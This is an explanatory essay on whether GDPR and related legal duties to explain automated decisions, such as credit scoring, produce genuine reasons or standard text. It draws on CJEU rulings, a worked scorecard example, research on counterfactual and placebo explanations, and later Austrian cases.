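# Do legal duties to explain automated decisions produce real reasons or standard text?

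## What must people be told when a machine decides about them?

Companies and public bodies use software to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a phone contract. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person with no human involved, or with a human involved only in name. Several laws require the company or public body to tell the person something about the decision. In the European Union, the main one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. American credit law and the EU's newer rules on online platforms and artificial intelligence impose similar duties.

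A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost her ten euros a month. It told her that her creditworthiness was too low, based on an automated assessment by a credit scoring firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whose judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out these facts.

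The customer knew her own finances and that the operator had refused her. The operator knew her rating but gave her no reason beyond the automated check, according to heise online's *ECJ*, a news report on the ruling. Only the scoring firm knew how the rating had come about. An expert appointed by a Vienna court later listed what she would need from the firm: the personal data behind each factor (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

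The firm's explanation made the refusal harder to understand. The firm disclosed a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". People with very good credit do not normally fail a credit check for ten euros a month. Richard de la Tour (2024), the court's advocate general, who proposes an answer before the judges rule, wrote in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the information did not appear to correspond to reality, because it did not reveal the profiling the firm had actually carried out.

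### The GDPR's provisions

Article 22 restricts the decisions themselves, giving people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) breaks this into three conditions: there must be a decision, software alone must make it, and the effect must be serious enough. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

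Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a bank employee weighs a score together with other evidence. It does apply if the employee approves whatever the screen shows. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". An outsider will find it hard to tell which happened. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes people's tendency to follow a computer's advice, partly because it looks rational and partly because following it lets them minimise their own responsibility.

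A similar difficulty arises when two companies share the work. The operator refused CK, but the scoring firm assessed CK. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The judges ruled this way partly because the bureau was best placed to explain the result, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. So a scoring firm can owe an explanation to a customer who never dealt with the firm. Under the GDPR, the firm is a controller, meaning the company or body that decides why and how to use personal data.

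Article 22 has three exceptions. Software may decide alone when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. The contract and consent exceptions could cover much ordinary consumer business. A company that relies on either must let the person ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain its own suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

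The authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds companies whether or not anyone invokes it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026). EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped the idea. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks on a final text must wait until the European Parliament has settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Britain has already changed its version of the GDPR, which since February 2026 has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with an exception for sensitive data.

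Three articles of the GDPR require companies to inform people about automated decisions. Article 13 applies when a company collects data directly from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else, as credit bureaus commonly do. Both require the company to give notice without being asked. Under Article 15(1)(h), the company must answer only if the person asks, by sending an access request. In the same words, all three require the company to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 12 adds that the company must write concisely and in plain language.

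This duty is firm only for decisions under Article 22, because the shared sentence requires the information "at least in those cases". A company that can show that a human really made the decision may therefore have to disclose much less.

None of these articles contains the word "explanation". The word appears in Recital 71, one of the numbered passages at the front of an EU law that set out the thinking behind it. Recitals can influence how judges interpret the law, but they are not binding (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). Recital 71 repeats the safeguards of Article 22 and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

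The difference matters because a person cannot bring a claim on a recital alone. A company could argue that the legislators deliberately kept a right to an explanation out of the binding part. The opposing argument is that a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it, so the binding part must already imply a right to an explanation. The CJEU accepted the second argument in CK's case, almost seven years after the GDPR began to apply, and drew on the recital to find "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h). The EU AI Act puts the word "explanation" in a binding article of its own, Article 86.

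### The system and the single decision

"Logic involved" can mean how the system works in general, including what data the company uses, how the model weighs them and what the score bands mean. This is the same for every applicant. It can also mean why the system produced a particular result for a particular person. For example, a scoring firm might describe its system by telling all applicants that it looks at age, address and payment history, and that payment history counts for most. If it tells one applicant that two late payments in March took her below the operator's cut-off, she has a reason for her refusal that she can compare with her bank statements.

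A company usually sends a notice under Article 13 or 14 before it has decided anything, so it can only describe the system. It normally answers an access request under Article 15 after the decision, when it could also give the reasons. But because the wording is identical in all three articles, a company may conclude that the law requires the same general description each time, and send its privacy notice again.

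Even the court's advisers have found it hard to separate explaining the system from explaining an individual result. In the SCHUFA case, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe thought that a person should receive an account of the method and "the reasons for a certain result". He then wrote that the company should in general provide the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level", which is information about the system. Another advocate general, Richard de la Tour, largely agreed but said more plainly that the right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

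The "equal weighting" that the scoring firm reported to CK describes its system in general. The firm could have sent the same standard text to anyone whose score drew on the same kinds of data. Austria's Federal Administrative Court found in 2019 that it did not enable her to understand how the firm had arrived at her score. General information does not tell a refused applicant how her own case was decided, but it is still useful. A person who learns beforehand that a lender uses addresses to score applicants can apply elsewhere, and a regulator can ask whether the lender should use them.

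### What an explanation is for

According to the CJEU, the right of access should let people check that a company holds correct data about them and processes it lawfully. If it does not, they can demand correction or erasure, object to the processing, or go to court for compensation. For automated decisions, the court said the main purpose of access is to let people express a view on the decision and contest it. It reasoned that these rights do not fully protect people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision before responding to it.

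These uses call for different information. To correct an error, a person needs to see the data, such as an unpaid bill that belongs to somebody with the same name. To contest a decision, they also need to know which data counted and how heavily, or they may dispute something that made no difference. Understanding is the easiest aim to meet and also the easiest to fake, because a plausible sentence can satisfy a reader who cannot test it. The Vienna court reasoned that if people could not verify what they received, any company could supply incorrect information and the right of access would be useless. In response, Richard de la Tour proposed a demanding standard under which the person should be able to confirm an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and criteria used and the result.

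Many people who are refused want to know what to change before they apply again. The GDPR does not mention this use of an explanation. These applicants need a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. The CJEU came close to recommending one. According to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. Some true reasons do not help an applicant decide what to change. She can pay off a debt but cannot change her date of birth, though she may have good grounds to contest a decision based on it.

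The answer CK received served none of these purposes. The data she saw were favourable, so she had no error to correct. The answer gave her no reason for the decision that she could dispute, and no idea what to do differently next time.

### Where the duties come from

The European rules began as limits on automated decisions, and duties to inform people developed around those limits. A French law of January 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, the predecessor of the GDPR, broadened this into a right not to be subject to automated individual decisions. The directive also let people ask for the logic involved in such decisions. Few people used Article 15, and it produced little case law, but the GDPR kept its structure almost intact. American legislators started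 with credit refusals. Under laws of the 1970s, a lender that turns down an applicant must give reasons, whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision.

### Discipline or paperwork

People who favour these duties expect them to influence companies even before anyone asks for an explanation. A company that must state its reasons has to know what they are, and it may reconsider using a factor it would be embarrassed to name. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, takes a cautiously hopeful view of the ruling in CK's case. People in most countries could already see the data in their credit reports, but the agencies had refused to say how they weighed that data. Now an agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The commentary calls this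 a first step, which seems about right, since the person may still not see all of the information.

Others doubt that the explanations are good enough to use. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, argues that when a model is too complex to follow, the available methods can only approximate, after the fact, how it reached a decision. The resulting explanation may be wrong and may earn undeserved trust, even if the company giving it is trying to be honest. Douglas would therefore limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough for people to trace from input to output.

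A more cynical objection is that companies will do the minimum and officials will accept it. CK's case gives this some support. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the scoring firm in October 2019, but the firm gave her nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, whose job was to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already told her enough. She was still trying to get her reasons when the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025. But without the duty, she would have had no claim to bring, and she might never have found out that the score the firm showed her was inconsistent with the refusal she received.

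## How can a real reason be told apart from a standard answer?

The scoring firm's answer to CK mentioned her own data. Five questions help identify what was wrong with it, and they apply to any such reply. Is the reply specific to the case? Is it faithful to the model? Is it complete about what mattered most? Can the person understand it? Can the person use it to contest the decision or change the outcome?

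A reply is specific if different data about the person would have changed it. A standard answer fails this test because the company could send it unchanged to the next applicant. Outsiders can check this without the company's help by comparing the replies that several people received.

A faithful explanation reports what caused the model's output. Nobody can check this from the letter without access to the model, or at least the chance to run it again with different data. When the model is complex, even the company may be unsure what caused the output.

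An explanation is complete if the company leaves out nothing that counted for more than the factors it names. It does not have to list every input, because a model may use hundreds, and a person who received them all would not understand the decision any better.

A good way to test whether people understand an explanation is to show them a slightly different case and ask what the model would do with it. This works better than asking whether they understood, because people are poor judges of their own understanding.

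A usable explanation helps people contest a decision or change the facts behind it. Sometimes only one of these is possible, since people can't change their date of birth but may be able to contest a decision based on it. Lawyers seem to care especially about usability. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several computer-generated explanations of a bank's credit decision, and gathered nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Whether they thought an explanation conformed to the GDPR depended closely on whether it would let people exercise their rights.

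### One applicant, four replies

An invented example shows how the tests come apart. A lender uses a scorecard, a table that awards points for facts about an applicant and adds them up. Everyone starts at 300 and needs 600 to pass. One applicant earns 150 points for payment history, 40 for time at her address, 30 out of a possible 100 for recent credit enquiries (the checks that lenders make when someone applies for credit) and 40 for existing accounts. Her total is 560, so the lender refuses her. It could write to her in any of these ways:

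- Template: "Unfortunately, your application did not meet our lending criteria on this occasion."
- Factors considered: "Our automated system looked at your payment history, time at address, recent credit enquiries and existing accounts."
- Principal reasons: "The main reasons for our decision were your recent credit enquiries and your payment history."
- Counterfactual: "You scored 560 and needed 600. With 70 points for recent credit enquiries instead of 30, you would have passed."

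| Reply | Specific | Faithful | Complete | Understandable | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | No | Trivially | No | Yes | No |
| Factors considered | No | Yes, about the system | No, it ranks nothing | Yes | Barely |
| Principal reasons | Yes | Yes | Depends on the benchmark | Partly | More for contesting |
| Counterfactual | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, once she knows how to earn points | More for changing |

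All four replies are true. The lender could send the same list of factors to the people it accepted, though the list looks thorough because it covers every input. The applicant can ask for the data behind each factor, but she cannot tell which of them led to her rejection.

With the principal reasons, she knows what to check. She can get her credit file, count the enquiries and dispute any that belong to somebody else, but she still does not know how far short she fell.

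The counterfactual gives her that, and she can check that 300 + 150 + 40 + 70 + 40 = 600. But she can't obtain points directly. The lender would have to add, for instance, that an applicant with only one enquiry in the past six months earns 70 points. Then she would know to stop applying for credit and wait. The reply also leaves out her payment history, so she may wrongly conclude that the lender was happy with it.

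Now suppose the lender writes that her income is too low for the amount she asked for. This reason is specific and clear, and it seems useful, but it is false because income is not on the scorecard. She might work extra hours for a year and be refused again. It is hard to call this reply better than the template, which at least does not mislead her about what to change.

### The main reason depends on the comparison

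The principal reasons in the example also need justifying. Her lowest score is the 30 for enquiries, but the four factors carry different numbers of points, so the raw scores do not show which one hurt her most. To work that out, the lender has to compare her with other applicants, who could be those who just passed or everyone who applied.

| | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
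|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 150 | 160 | −10 | 185 | −35 |
| Time at address | 40 | 45 | −5 | 55 | −15 |
| Recent enquiries | 30 | 60 | −30 | 50 | −20 |
| Existing accounts | 40 | 35 | +5 | 45 | −5 |
| Total, with the starting 300 | 560 | 600 | −40 | 635 | −75 |

This applicant's main problem is enquiries when she is compared with those who just passed (30 points behind), but payment history when she is compared with all applicants (35 points behind). Her existing accounts are a small strength in the first comparison and a small weakness in the second.

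Both rankings are correct, but they compare her with different groups. The first compares her with people who were barely approved. They tend to have middling payment records much like hers, so payment history does little to separate her from them. The second compares her with the whole pool, which includes many people with excellent records, so hers looks poor. The first comparison is probably closer to what she wants to know, which is what kept her from being approved. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the official commentary on American credit rules accepts both.

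Naming two reasons reduces the problem here, because enquiries and payment history are the top two under either comparison. A lender that names only one can choose the comparison that gives the reason it prefers, and its letter will still be true. It could remove most of the ambiguity by stating in half a sentence whom it compared the applicant with.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation compares the applicant with the pass mark, so it doesn't require a choice between averages. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different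 one next time.

A counterfactual explanation has two parts. The first is that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values. The second is that the model would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Many changes would meet this definition, and the ideal one is the smallest. A computer can search for it by comparing imaginary applicants who would pass and picking the one most similar to the real applicant.

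"Nearest" requires a way to add up pounds and years. The usual method divides each change by how widely that variable varies among the people in the lender's data:

distance = (change in income ÷ spread of incomes) + (change in years in the job ÷ spread of years) + …

Counterfactuals are attractive to companies because they can explain a decision without revealing the model, which protects trade secrets. People also do not have to follow millions of internal variables. Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, a view the CJEU has since rejected. They wanted companies to give counterfactuals for all automated decisions, including favourable ones.

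Barocas and colleagues object that these explanations are useful only under assumptions that are easy to miss. One assumption concerns how distance is measured, since the spread in the data has little to do with how hard a change is for a particular person. In one lender's data, $5,000 of income might count the same as a year in the job, while in a competitor's it might take $10,000. If an applicant could pass with either $7,000 more income or one more year in her job, the first lender would advise her to stay in the job and the second to earn more. The problem is starker on the invented scorecard because everything is already in points. Forty more points for enquiries is no nearer than 20 for enquiries and 20 for payment history, so the lender picked enquiries without any mathematical need to.

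Another assumption is that a person can change one thing without changing anything else. Taking a better-paid job raises an applicant's income but resets her length of employment, which may lose her the loan anyway. If she waits for a raise instead, both improve, and she may need less extra income than the lender said. Similarly, the scorecard applicant could gain 70 points for enquiries by not applying for credit for six months. But if she also moves house and the lender gives no points for a new address, she loses that gain and returns to 560.

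The model might also score people with two to four years in a job above people with five or more, so that an applicant who overshoots the target is rejected. The lender may also retrain the model before she reapplies. According to their critics, Wachter and colleagues suggested that the law address retraining by treating the counterfactual as a promise, which the lender must honour if the applicant makes the change. Even then, the lender might promise a loan at a high interest rate when a different change would have earned her a lower one. The lender decides which rate to explain, and could pick the most profitable one.

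Like several other recent works, *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) distinguishes an explanation from "recourse", a course of action that will actually bring about the desired result. It cites Karimi and colleagues for the argument that counterfactuals show people where they need to get to but not how to get there. Showing them how requires knowledge of cause and effect in the person's life, which the lender's model does not contain.

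*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank gives her a counterfactual, advising her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save it for two years. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also do, and that neither her higher income nor her being 34 will matter. She may be right if the bank's model is simple, but if it is complicated, her plan can fail even when the counterfactual is correct. She cannot tell from the letter which kind of model the bank has.

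The proposed solution is for the bank to state the limits of its explanation. In an example built on German credit data, the applicant learns that savings of more than 100 marks will be enough as long as she does not open a checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that changing jobs might. This seems a clear improvement, and a lender using a scorecard would only need to add one sentence saying that the result holds as long as the applicant's other scores do not fall.

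Even better advice may not tell an applicant why she was refused, because the easiest thing to change may not be what counted most. Barocas and colleagues distinguish guidance on what to do next from a justification, which people deserve because they should know what others held against them. A lender that gives only guidance could hide that its decision depended largely on something like race, and leave the applicant believing that the outcome was within her control. Offering many counterfactuals would help, but each one reveals a bit more of the model, and companies that want to keep it secret will stop early.

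Counterfactual explanations are not always easier to follow. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a user study on loan decisions, people reported understanding counterfactuals less well than explanations based on the features of the application (p = 0.015). But 12 participants complained that the feature-based explanations were hard to understand, and some said the reasoning behind the rules was missing.

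### Why satisfied readers prove little

Asking customers whether they are happy with a company's explanations is a doubtful test of whether the reasons are real. The best-known reason to distrust their answers comes from an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies at a New York university and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard either an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush".

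When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. So the empty reason raised agreement only when the favour was small, and a refused loan is surely closer to the large favour in what is at stake.

The small-favour result is also less reliable than its fame suggests, since it rests on groups of 15 or 16 people. The statistician Andrew Gelman pooled the small and large favours and found that 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given an empty reason and 62.5% when given a real one (*mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, 2024). The empty reason added 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, which is compatible with no effect. Two of Folkes's further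 copying-machine experiments, with 42 and 96 people, did not replicate the original result (*Mindlessness or mindfulness*, 1984). People complied less when the reason was poor, such as not wanting to wait, which suggests that they were listening. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got placebos, such as a note that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The median rating of trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3 out of 5 with no explanation, 4 with placebos and 5 with real explanations. When the app recommended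 salad for lunch, four people in the placebo group and four in the real-explanation group chose it, but nobody in the group without explanations did.

Ten people per group, all with a background in IT, are too few to support a firm conclusion, and other experiments point the other way. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer followed the AI's advice when it came with bogus explanations than when it came with none. People can evidently spot a bad explanation when they know something about the subject, as they do with pictures and pop songs, but few applicants know much about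 credit scoring.

In a larger experiment, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (*Beyond Satisfaction*, 2025) measured what people learned about an unfamiliar subject. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. During practice, one group read real explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group read placebo explanations, for example that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. A third group read no explanations.

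In a later test without help, the real-explanation group was wrong by 2.52 years on average, the placebo group by 3.05 and the group given no explanation by 2.87. The placebos had taught people nothing, yet those who read them were as satisfied with the software as those who read real explanations. They were no happier with their practice, however, than people who got no explanation. The advantage of real explanations over none fell just short of significance on this measure of error, though it was significant for the bonuses that people earned. Shymanski and colleagues also cite work by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test.

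Language models can now turn a model's output into fluent paragraphs, so pleasing text is easy to produce. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested such paragraphs on two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, using five tasks about energy forecasts. The paragraphs did not improve accuracy on any task, but they raised confidence, and a placebo control indicated that the presence of text mattered more than its content. Because the readers were language models, this is at best a hint about how people would react.

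People might still notice that one kind of explanation is fairer than another. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested four kinds on invented decisions about loans, insurance, promotions and frozen bank accounts. One gave the influence of each input, another showed how far each input would have to change to alter the result, a third described a similar past case, and the fourth gave statistics for people of the same age, sex or occupation. The 19 people interviewed had strong views about them. One asked what anyone could do with the information that 1.5% of women had had their accounts frozen.

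The team then ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation, or none, and the kind made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. In the second, 65 people saw all four kinds for the same applicant, and their ratings differed clearly. They rated the explanation based on a similar past case as less fair than the one that showed what would have to change. Someone who applies to several lenders might be able to compare explanations in this way, but most people who are refused credit have one letter from one lender.

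## What must a company explain under the GDPR?

A year before the GDPR began to apply, lawyers were arguing about whether it would oblige companies to explain individual decisions. Researchers, journalists and government bodies had said it created a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that it offered only a "right to be informed", which would let people learn how a system worked in general but not why it had decided against them.

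Wachter and colleagues checked which GDPR articles might contain a right to an explanation of specific decisions. Only a non-binding recital mentioned an explanation, and the notices under Articles 13 and 14 come too early to contain reasons. The remaining possibility was access requests under Article 15. Based on how national laws and courts had treated the similar right in the 1995 directive, they concluded that it covered only how a system works in general. The drafting history also supported their reading, because an earlier draft of the GDPR had included a right to an explanation of specific decisions and the legislators seemed to have left it out on purpose.

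Selbst and Powles replied later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued from the word "meaningful" that the information must be meaningful to the person affected, who has a right to contest the decision. If the company's account of the system leaves her unable to do so, they argued, the company has not complied, whether or not the article contains the word "explanation". Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, summarises their view as a claim that the transparency duties inherently require more than procedural information.

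The distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision is also less clear for simple models, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledged. If a company fully discloses a simple model, people can predict the reasons for a decision before the company makes it. The refused applicant in the scorecard example could use the table of points to calculate her own score of 560. The dispute therefore mattered most where a company kept its model secret or could not understand it.

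Wachter and colleagues added that even if the right to an explanation existed, it would apply only to decisions that fall under Article 22. The CJEU has since agreed with Selbst and Powles about what an explanation must contain, but courts are still disputing the Article 22 limit.

### A score as a decision

The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) describes a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but it would not say which elements it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions themselves. She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state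 of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected her request in June 2020.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014, under an older statute, that SCHUFA's score formula, weights and choice of comparison groups were trade secrets that outweighed the interest in transparency. Blasek (2025) describes the ruling and its effect on applicants in a set of conference slides. The bank refused them because of the score but did not explain it, and SCHUFA sent them general information about scoring, on the ground that it had made no automated decision itself.

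The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which heard OQ's appeal, saw that applicants could be left without an explanation if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not owe one, and the lender would owe one but lack the information to give it. The court also noted that the score normally determined whether the lender would offer a contract and on what terms.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information found this understandable in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), a press release issued on the day of the ruling. Banks rely heavily on credit bureau scores that they cannot check. The commissioner thought the same reasoning would apply to software that sorts job applications or picks patients for a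 medical study. To keep such software from counting as the decision-maker, an employer would need someone with the expertise and time to question its proposals.

The ruling helps applicants less when a lender says the score was only one of several factors. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, pointed out that the ruling left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone would prove it. Applicants need to know how the lender used the score to claim an explanation, but usually only the lender knows.

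### The procedure and principles actually applied

The SCHUFA ruling settled who owes the explanation. CK's case, which the CJEU had suspended in the meantime, was about what it must contain.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the scoring firm to disclose the logic of its assessment, and the firm challenged the order, claiming a trade secret. After the firm lost and the city refused to enforce the ruling, the Administrative Court of Vienna had to specify what the firm must do. Its expert's list included the scores that the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, which were meant to let her check all the other items. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

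The CJEU began with the wording, which varies between the official languages. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, to "relevant" in Romanian and to "important" in Spanish and Polish. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It read "logic" just as broadly, noting that the Czech text refers to procedure and the Polish to principles. On this reading, the phrase covers all relevant information about how software used personal data to reach a specific result.

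The court then considered the purpose of the right and Recital 71, and derived from them a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result. It did not discuss the earlier draft that Wachter and colleagues had relied on. The court used the recital to interpret a binding article, so a company can no longer gain much by pointing out that the recital itself is not binding.

A company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" matters for CK because the very good score the firm had shown her did not fit the refusal. The court said that if the firm had withheld the profile it produced for the operator, she was entitled to see it as part of her own data. The firm also had to explain how it had arrived at the real result and why this differed from the one it had shown her.

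The court ruled that a company cannot comply by just sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. CK would learn nothing from a formula unless she knew which values to put into it, and a full account of the steps could make it hard to find the one that led to her rejection. A company also cannot avoid explaining its system by claiming that it is too complicated.

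The minimum a company must explain is less clear. In one passage, the judges wrote that the description must let people understand which of their data the company used. The lender in the scorecard example could claim that its list of factors meets this requirement. But the judges had already said that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it, and the list would not tell the applicant why the lender refused her. Together, these passages should make the list inadequate on its own.

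The counterfactual reply is safer because the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept such an explanation. But it made the suggestion to one court about one kind of profiling, and companies do not have to follow it.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to find out if the firm's information was true. She can check the data that went into the score, because a separate part of Article 15 gives her access to them. The judges required the firm to describe the logic it actually used, so a false explanation breaks the law. But they gave her no way to test the description, so a person who receives a false one may never find out. They did not take up the expert's list of other scores or the advocate general's demand for an "objectively verifiable" link between method and result.

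### Trade secrets

The firm's main defence had been secrecy. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Austria's data protection act went further and, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret.

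The CJEU held that a country cannot fix the outcome in advance like this, because EU law requires somebody to weigh the interests in each case. A company that thinks an answer would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority (the regulator that enforces the GDPR) or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This carries little risk for the company, since supervisory authority staff have a duty of professional secrecy.

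A company can therefore no longer judge its own claim to secrecy, but applicants may still not see many formulas. The court repeated that protecting secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information", which leaves room to refuse some of it. It gave no guidance on how much weight a secret should carry. Since a formula on its own is a poor explanation, an authority could reasonably decide that the applicant doesn't need it.

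The procedure could also make explanations more accurate. An authority that holds the real formula can run the applicant's data through it and see whether the company's explanation fits the result. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court could check if the information matched reality, but the CJEU's answer covered only the weighing of interests. It remains unclear whether an authority must also check the explanation, though it is better placed to do so than anyone else outside the company.

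### Metikoš's objection

Metikoš (2025) argues in *A Procedural Sedative* that the ruling turned a tool for holding companies to account into one that merely calms people. The company writes the explanation and decides what to include, though it has an interest in avoiding blame. He reads the ruling as excluding technical information such as the formula and the training data, without which outsiders can hardly assess a system.

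This slightly overstates the ruling, because the court said only that a formula alone is not enough. An authority could still order a company to supply one alongside a readable explanation. But the judgment does not entitle applicants to the formula, so in most cases the effect will probably be what Metikoš expects.

He also complains that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. That reading of the law is hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied". His technical argument is stronger. Some methods produce contradictory explanations of the same complex model, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. A company could then pick the explanation it likes best without knowing whether it is false. Like Douglas, he would prefer simple models for high-stakes decisions, but the CJEU did not require them.

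Metikoš also expects companies to use the trade-secret procedure to stall. Supervisory authorities are already overloaded, and they must weigh another set of interests each time a company claims secrecy.

Mike is more favourable. On his reading, the explanation must concern the specific decision and enable the person to contest it, and a company can no longer refuse outright by invoking trade secrets. He concedes that if companies disclose only selected information, people may find it hard to look for bias or errors. Still, OQ received only a score and a broad outline of SCHUFA's methods, and the commissioner took no further action. A company that sent the same reply today would be in breach if its score had determined the outcome. Mike seems to be right about what the court required, but Metikoš's doubts are about what people will get in practice, and the later cases are better evidence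 of that.

### Austrian and German cases since the ruling

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit bureaus and told them to expect a high standard. A general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and the answer had to address the individual's case. Bureaus that pleaded trade secrets would have to submit them to the authority, which warned that it could fine those that failed to answer properly or to cooperate. This is close to an official ban on standard answers, though the word "probably" leaves bureaus some room to use them.

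PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a May 2025 case in which Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to a complaint that was more than six years old. A credit bureau had sent the complainant a three-page reply in November 2018. It denied making automated decisions and claimed to hold no specific scores for the complainant. The court proceedings revealed that the bureau had sent companies scores indicating "very good creditworthiness" in 2016 and 2018. The bureau pleaded trade secrets but never submitted them, despite the court's repeated requests. The court rejected the plea and gave the bureau four weeks to explain.

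Both sides can find support in this case. The bureau delayed for years, as Metikoš would predict, although the court itself had suspended the case to wait for the CJEU. But once the CJEU had ruled, the bureau could not win by withholding its secrets. The false denial also shows why access to the underlying data matters, because without the court the complainant would not have known that there was anything to explain.

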